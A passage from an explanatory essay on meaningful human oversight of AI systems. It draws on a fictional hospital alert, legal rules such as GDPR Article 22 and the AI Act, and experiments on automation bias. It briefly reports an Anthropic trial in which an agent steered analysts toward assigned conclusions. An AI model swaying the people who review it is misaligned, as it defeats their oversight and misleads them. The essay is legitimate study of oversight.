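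The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear. The trial had 50 participants, one fictional task and synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to take sides. The researchers registered their plan of analysis only after the first 17 participants had begun, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. This matters more for the less robust findings than for the 72-point difference. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Although the main result does not flatter that product, a replication by outsiders with another company's agent would be more convincing.

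Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent without a coin flip to assign it a side, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed different analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use an agent could push them all the same way. Ten teams that reached the same conclusion might then seem to have confirmed it independently.

### Can a presentation be neutral?

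A defender of neutral prediction can rightly answer that framing affects only the reader, and that a 32% risk remains 32% in any format. But Jeffrey's division of labour also relies on the doctor and the vet applying their own values to that number. If the presentation changes how much weight they give to risk, as it did in Green and Chen's experiment, those values are no longer entirely their own.

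No presentation can avoid framing completely. A screen has to show something first, and it needs a default for when the doctor does not respond. Showing both the 32% and the 68% removes one source of framing, but the designer still has to decide whether to add the average patient's risk, the woman's wishes or the likely benefit of a visit. Adding everything would bury the important facts, which would also influence the decision.

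Some presentations are still better than others. A format that makes readers count the same deaths twice is worse than one that doesn't, whatever their values. Designers can test for such errors by asking readers simple comprehension questions, such as which treatment leaves more patients alive after five years. They can also show different versions to different people and see whether the decisions differ. If the decisions differ, the designers need to justify their choice of version.

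To reduce the influence of a one-sided presentation, the team behind the Anthropic trial suggests that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner proposes standing instructions that require an agent to point out each choice on which a competent analyst might differ, and to explain why. The trial did not test these measures. They also take time, so they suit an analyst with an hour to spare better than a doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe. A clear recommendation may be the best format for that doctor.

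## What makes human approval meaningful

Many of the analysts in the Anthropic trial would probably have signed a different recommendation if a few coin flips had gone the other way. A signature shows that a person agreed with a recommendation, but not what would have made them disagree.

Human approval is meaningful for a particular kind of fault if the reviewer would probably have noticed that fault had it been present, could have changed the result, and would have done so. The same approval can therefore be meaningful for one kind of fault but not another. A doctor who finds a patient with pneumonia sitting up and chatting can dismiss a false alarm, but she cannot tell from the visit that the hospital trained its model on a poor target. Agreement alone is also weak evidence that approval is meaningful, because a doctor who confirms 100 alerts in a row may have examined 100 sick patients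 or not examined anyone.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines oversight by its results, calling it "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. By that standard, careful review of a nearly perfect system would hardly count as meaningful, since there would be almost nothing to improve.

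### Four conditions, tried on a ward doctor

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the idea into four conditions. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only with all four:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and what would help.
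- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, such as wanting to prevent harm.

The doctor in the fictional hospital seems to have causal power, because "confirm" sends the rapid response team and "dismiss" stops it. If the hospital sent the team after ten minutes whatever the doctor pressed, "dismiss" would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The EDPS describes a real case where this power was missing. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The ward doctor's power is also limited, since it mostly covers the 150 flagged patients.

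Epistemic access is weaker because the phone shows a band instead of the patient's risk, and it does not show that 60% of alerts are false. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and a badly designed interface or a lack of time can make that search fail. The doctor can get some of the most useful cues by walking to the bedside.

Self-control depends on working conditions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion can have the same effect on someone working on a hospital ward at four in the morning. Sterz and colleagues do not require slow deliberation, so someone who hits a stop button just before a factory robot injures a worker still counts as self-controlled.

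Most doctors want their patients to be safe, so they appear to meet the fourth condition. But the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc points out that with decision support, the person overseeing the system is typically also the one using it. The ward doctor has to look for faults in the alert while using it to get through a list of patients. Making doctors answer for their choices can help or hurt. If the hospital requires a written reason for every dismissed alert, some doctors will examine patients more carefully, and others will press "confirm" to avoid the form.

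The fourth condition also contains a value judgment. The hospital's threshold of 20% treats a missed patient as four times as bad as a wasted visit. If a doctor thinks the ratio should be 20 and confirms nearly everything, it is unclear whether those intentions are fitting. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer should intend to reduce risk while giving suitable consideration to other interests. They deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the definition can suit many settings. That is reasonable in a general definition, but it leaves open whose ratio the doctor should apply.

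### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe a person, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. They were writing mainly about weapons and doubted that a person "in the loop" was enough, since that person might be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

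The first condition, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the need to track facts with a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program had learned to look for snow. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined fails in a similar way, because it tracked spending when the hospital's reason for using it was illness.

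The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers who built the ward alert know its weaknesses but believe that responsibility lies with the doctors, while the doctors accept the responsibility but think the alert is more accurate than it is. Even though everyone is acting in good faith, the hospital fails the condition because no one person meets both requirements.

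Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. A system that called the team automatically could meet both if it responded to the right facts and the people in charge understood it. A system with a "confirm" button could still fail both. Some critics of autonomous weapons, however, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately do not specify whose reasons a system must track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later answer by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who distinguish reasons close to an action from more distant ones. When the doctor presses "dismiss" and no team comes, the system has followed the doctor's immediate intention, but it may still be failing the hospital's more distant aim of reaching every patient in danger. Meaningful control also does not make an action good.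 A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has proper control of a system, people may still blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

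One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had put off repairs to a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks.

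In another example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. Days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been watching her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

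Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the story became public. Her argument is based on a few famous accidents, so it shows how misplaced blame can arise but not how often.

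The hospital's sign-off makes it possible to blame a doctor without establishing that the doctor was responsible. Suppose a doctor dismisses an alert at 3 a.m. and the patient dies. The record will show the doctor's name, the time and the word "dismissed". It will probably not show how many false alarms the doctor had already answered that night, or who set the threshold that produced them. According to Sterz and colleagues, the doctor is morally responsible only if the first three conditions held, and the record contains evidence for only one of them, the doctor's ability to respond to the alert.

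Reviewers may sense whether their choice is meaningful. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Doctors whose hospital gives them only a formal choice could therefore be officially to blame for a result without feeling responsible for it.

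### Checking for errors and checking for values

A reviewer checks for errors by comparing an output with a fact, and for values by comparing it with other choices that somebody could have made. The ward doctor is much better placed for the first task than for the second:

| Question about the alert | What would answer it | Can the doctor find out before approving? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the pulse reading right? | Taking the pulse again | Yes |
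| Does the patient look ill? | An examination | Yes |
| Do 32% of such patients deteriorate? | The outcomes of many patients | No |
| Should the system predict death or intensive care at all? | The hospital's aims and the other possible targets | No |
| Is a miss four times as bad as a wasted visit? | The threshold, the harm each error does, and a judgment about the two | Rarely |
| Who will wait longer if the team comes here? | The list of other patients | Sometimes |

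The third question is factual, but no single case can answer it. Even a perfect error check at the bedside will therefore miss some errors, which someone with more data has to find.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses checks for inaccuracy and unfairness with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell faulty outputs from sound ones) from their response bias (how readily they report a fault when they see some sign of one). The analysis is straightforward for inaccuracy, because a researcher can count how many wrong outputs the reviewer caught. For unfairness, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. In the COMPAS dispute, a reviewer who used ProPublica's standard would have reported a fault, while one who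 used Northpointe's would not have.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to select interview candidates from ten women and ten men. The system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three women (30%) and four men (40%), so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. But the difference is only one person, and the company might still consider the selection fair. European courts have tended to judge discrimination by context more than by a fixed ratio, so the person reviewing the selection would not have to accept the provider's rule.

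The example also shows why it matters how many cases a reviewer sees. Someone who reads one applicant's file cannot calculate either selection rate. Similarly, researchers saw the effect of the care-management score's target only when they compared thousands of records.

A value check can become an error check if a law or a hospital board has settled on a standard, such as a maximum difference between two groups. A reviewer can then compare the system's results with that standard, as one would compare a dose with a prescription. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that alerts a reviewer when an output may be unfair, so the reviewer does not have to spot the pattern alone. Somebody still has to decide which differences the monitor should report.

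Reviewers of single cases can also recognize some values better than anyone else. The woman with pneumonia may not want intensive care, and the doctor who talks to her can act on that. People who review many cases gradually learn how the system trades one kind of error for another. The nurses whose complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts did not need to know how the model worked. But they had to complain to people who could pause the system, because dismissing each alert would not have changed the threshold.

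### The verification dilemma

Even checking for errors can seem self-defeating when a reviewer can verify an output only by doing the work again. Suppose a proper check of a patient takes ten minutes. If the doctors examine all 1,000 patients, they need about 167 hours, and the alert saves them no work. They could save that time by approving its output without examining anyone, but then their approval does nothing to verify it.

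The first half of the dilemma depends on how long checking takes. Let D be the time needed to do a task by hand, V the time needed to check an output, and r the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects and has to redo. With automation and review, each case takes V + rD on average, which is less than D only when

V < (1 − r)D.

If a task takes ten minutes by hand and reviewers reject 20% of the outputs, each check has to take less than eight minutes to save time. If checking takes as long as doing the task, it saves no time even when reviewers approve every output.

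For many tasks, checking an answer is far quicker than finding one. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. A lawyer may need an afternoon to find a court ruling that supports an argument, but only five minutes to read one that a system has found. Checking for omissions saves less time. Reading the ruling will show whether the system described it accurately, but not whether a better one exists, and finding that out could take the rest of the afternoon.

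Predictions are hard to check because the outcome is not yet known at the time of approval. The doctor can only make a second estimate, using evidence that the model lacks. The alert can still save work by narrowing the search. Examining only the 150 flagged patients takes 25 hours, instead of 167 for all patients, but it leaves 40 deteriorating patients unexamined.

A check can be useful even if it falls short of redoing the work, so the second half of the dilemma, which treats any such check as worthless, is too strong. Suppose that after a one-minute look at the chart, a doctor dismisses 45 of the 90 false alarms, but also dismisses the alerts for 3 of the 60 patients who will deteriorate. Leaving aside the minute itself, this avoids 15 wasted visits for each extra missed patient. The quick look is well worth having for a hospital that considers a miss four times as bad as a wasted visit,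 but it does more harm than confirming every alert for someone who considers a miss 20 times as bad. Whether a partial check is useful therefore depends on the same ratio as the threshold.

An organisation can also save reviewers' time by sending them only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system goes ahead if the set has only one answer, and a person picks if it has several. For certain tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set. But reviewers never see the cases in which the set's only answer is wrong, and someone has to decide whether 95% is high enough.

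Staff can address that gap by thoroughly checking a random sample of outputs. If 2% of all outputs have a certain fault, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one example is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only one output in 1,000 has the fault, the chance is about 10%. The hospital could likewise examine a random 100 of its 850 unflagged patients and expect to find four or five who are about to deteriorate, which would give it a rough idea of how many it is missing.

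The hospital can learn about the system by reviewing a sample of cases, but this does not help the 750 patients outside the sample. Sampling works for faults that recur and for those the hospital can still correct afterwards. A patient who is hours from death needs someone to check her own case. Sampling does let reviewers look at many cases together, which they must do to notice which patients are being passed over. Institutional oversight of the kind Ben Green has proposed would build on this kind of review.

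### What the law counts as human involvement

Laws on automated decisions have to specify how much human involvement they require. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

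The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. European data protection authorities have responded with guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the authorities require causal power and some epistemic access.

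SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lose protection, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the score was produced. The ruling rejects the claim that a company which only predicts leaves the decision to others, at least where others nearly always follow the prediction. The court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before it no longer draws strongly on it.

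In the fictional hospital, a doctor approves or dismisses each alert, so the decisions about the 150 flagged patients are not solely automated if the doctor's review is real. Nobody reviews the other 850 patients, so if not flagging a patient counts as a decision about them, that decision is solely automated.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). The new rules are more permissive than the old ones, because an organisation may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.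 This does not apply where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The statute does not define "meaningful", but the government can make regulations about what does and does not qualify.

In the United States, California has taken up the same problem in the workplace. SB 947 became law in September 2026, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would have required those relying "primarily" on one to use a human reviewer who also gathered other relevant information. Gathering other evidence is harder than approving an output, although a manager who reads the system's report first may look mainly for evidence that fits it.

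Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly binds the companies that build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

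These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas the Act lists, including hiring and credit. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

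As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They see several problems with it. The builder has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on workload and working conditions, which the hospital or employer controls. A builder might only add a warning to the manual, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should be read as demanding measures that work. Builders might also encourage reviewers to reject too many outputs, since the Act does not warn against that error. And automation bias would be hard to prove in court from a single decision. Experts might have to look for signs such as time stamps showing that a reviewer approved 200 files at two seconds each.

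Sterz and colleagues find most of their four conditions in the Act, though it contains little about intentions. They also note that the Act's list of what overseers should understand omits the system's inputs. The list also doesn't expressly mention the cost ratio behind a threshold or the other targets the builder could have chosen. An overseer could therefore understand everything on the list and still be unable to check the system for value judgments.

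The FDA's test for exempt decision-support software is close to an epistemic access requirement. A health professional must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and must not be meant to "rely primarily" on them. But the test concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, so a product that clearly explains every recommendation can pass even if the doctors on a busy ward never read the explanations.

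## Automation bias: what experiments show about reviewers

A hospital could give its doctors clear explanations, enough time and full authority to disagree with an alert, and still not know whether they would follow a wrong one. Psychologists test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

In the fictional hospital, a doctor could misuse the ward alert in several ways:

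- An error of commission means following wrong advice. The doctor confirms one of the 90 false alarms although the patient is plainly well.
- An error of omission means missing something because the system did not flag it. The doctor walks past one of the 40 deteriorating patients without an alert, but would have noticed the patient if the hospital had no alert system.
- Automation neglect means giving good advice too little weight. The doctor glances at one of the 60 true alerts, dismisses it, and the patient gets worse.

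Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows a wrong alert, and errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Neglect is the opposite fault, in which a reviewer dismisses a correct alert. A hospital that urges its doctors to be more suspicious of alerts may get fewer errors of commission but more neglect. Human sign-off can do little about errors of omission, because doctors sign off only on patients the system flags.

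The distinction between omission and commission comes from research on aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. People with the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect, did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag (omission) and followed its wrong instructions (commission) even when these contradicted their training and gauges that were always right. In a 2010 review of the field, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

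Most of the recent medical experiments use systems that give advice on every case, so the results show more about how reviewers follow wrong advice than about how they miss problems that a system does not flag.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group:

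| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Because the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, part of each gap may reflect how much the right suggestions helped.

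Experience seems to have protected readers better in a smaller experiment on brain scans, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment does not show that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias.

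Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong. The doctor does best by always following the system, even though this means following it when it is wrong. An experiment shows bias only if people follow advice more than its reliability and their other evidence justify. The flight simulator experiment met that standard because the gauges that contradicted the aid were always right. The mammogram experiment is harder to interpret because the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

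### Radiologists who misweighted good predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compares radiologists with an ideal reader who gives every piece of evidence the right weight. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of each abnormality. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was a real system that used only the X-ray, with no planted errors. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

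The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also reduced accuracy when the radiologists alone would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

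Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two mistakes best fit these results. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, an error called automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although the AI had analyzed the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and correctly puts one patient's chance of having it at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI puts the same patient's chance at 40%, which makes the odds six times the average patient's.

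- If the AI has found evidence independent of what the radiologist saw, the radiologist should multiply 3 to 7 by 6. That gives odds of 18 to 7, or 72%.
- If the AI has only reacted to the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 30%.
- A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and ends up at 51%.

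If the AI's estimate is based only on the shadow the radiologist already considered, the radiologist has counted it twice and moved from a correct 30% to an incorrect 51%. Counting the same evidence twice can leave someone worse off than they would be without the advice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that neglect alone, meaning giving useful advice too little weight, cannot do this. Someone who neglects the advice gains less than they could, but still does at least as well on average as without it.

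Automation neglect is compatible with the results of the mammogram experiment, because people can give advice too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray. The best arrangement usually gave a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The split depends on a value judgment about how bad it is to miss an abnormality. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100, but people should be involved in about half of the cases if the cost is high enough. The calculation also needed a measure of how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. The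 researchers inferred this from the radiologists' own recommendations, and found that the median radiologist treated a false negative as twice as bad.

RSNA (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have also called for separating the roles of radiologists and AI. But Agarwal and colleagues say that many more cases should go to a radiologist using AI if radiologists learn to combine the evidence correctly.

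Some radiologists may already be better at this than others. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment with a wider range of diagnoses. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more, perhaps because they knew better when they needed help. For both traits, a typical difference between radiologists went with a gap of less than one percentage point in how much they gained. The result for confidence was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

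### An AI that slowly fails

Approval is also supposed to protect patients if a system that used to work well breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They played 40 recorded heart sounds to 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, who classified each sound as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

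The researchers had edited the advice. It was correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the final block, the pictures on the screen came from different recordings than the sounds, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

In the first block, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly, while the AI was right for about 90% of them. Participants must have rejected correct advice more often than they caught the one wrong suggestion, so the results were worse than the AI's alone. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, and participants classified 58% of the sounds correctly. Since there were only two possible answers, they followed the wrong advice for the remaining sounds, about 42%.

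Half of the participants answered once before they saw the advice. The accuracy of these initial answers did not fall significantly from block to block, which suggests that the sounds were not getting harder. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed some.

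Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell along with their trust in the AI, and seems to have fallen sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim that the AI was 96% accurate led some participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system.

### Fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

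Participants were equally likely to follow the fair system and the discriminatory one, so their approval did not filter out the discriminatory recommendations. However, EU Policy Lab (2024), the team that ran the study, wrote in an early account that participants "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove the influence of participants' own prejudices.

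One possible reason is that a single recommendation rarely looks discriminatory, as in the earlier example of the company choosing interview candidates. A report on many past recommendations could help.

Interviews and workshops after the experiment also suggest that the professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. Some reviewers may therefore notice an unfair recommendation and approve it anyway because they do not think it is their job to object, and better information would not change that. The professionals asked for clearer rules about when to override the system. Somebody with authority over values would have to write those rules.

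### When people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found more mixed results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also tended to fall short of the better one when the task was to choose between options, and did better when it was to create something, such as text or images.

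People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at telling when it is wrong, which would explain part of this pattern. The heart-sound experiment fits the pattern only partly. When the AI was very reliable, participants made its results worse. When it was unreliable, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have without it.

Whether combining human judgment with an AI system has failed depends on the alternative. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an AI system in 90%, and doctors using the system in 85%. If a hospital would never let the system decide alone, buying it raises accuracy by five percentage points. But if the hospital could automate the task, keeping doctors involved lowers accuracy by five points, though it may have other reasons to do so, such as wanting someone to answer for the decision. Schlicker and colleagues say that anyone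 who relies on human oversight should first decide which comparison counts as success.

These percentages also don't reflect how the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms, so a doctor who lowers overall accuracy by calling back healthy patients may still be doing what the hospital wants.

### Explanations

Regulators often hope that explanations will help people catch a system's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of real patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

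Each participant saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that some of these heatmaps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

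Without any AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A heatmap over someone's ribs shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why, and a busy doctor may not think of bone density as the reason.

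The same figures show how an imperfect model can be useful on average and still treat some patients badly. If a share b of the predictions came from the biased model and the rest from the standard one, then without explanations the average change in accuracy would be

(1 − b) × 2.9 − b × 11.3,

which is positive as long as b is below about 20%. A hospital where the bias affects 10% of patients would therefore diagnose more accurately overall with this AI than without it. But if the bias is the one about age, everyone in that 10% is over 80, and their diagnoses get worse so that other people's can get better. Average accuracy cannot show whether that trade is acceptable.

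The evidence is similar for another kind of image explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw the explanations, but this further gain was not statistically significant. These results are for explanations that mark parts of an image. A written explanation, which a doctor can compare with the patient's notes step by step, might work differently.

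### Training and warnings

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

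Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed set contained three sound recommendations, so the errors probably lowered scores by more than this average in the cases where they occurred. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

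Doctors in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial could not test this because every participant had taken the training.

A warning tied to the particular case did help in a trial published in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six patients with optional recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. For all the doctors, the recommendations for three of the patients contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light beside each recommendation. The colour depended on the average accuracy rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. Doctors with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points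 higher than doctors without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

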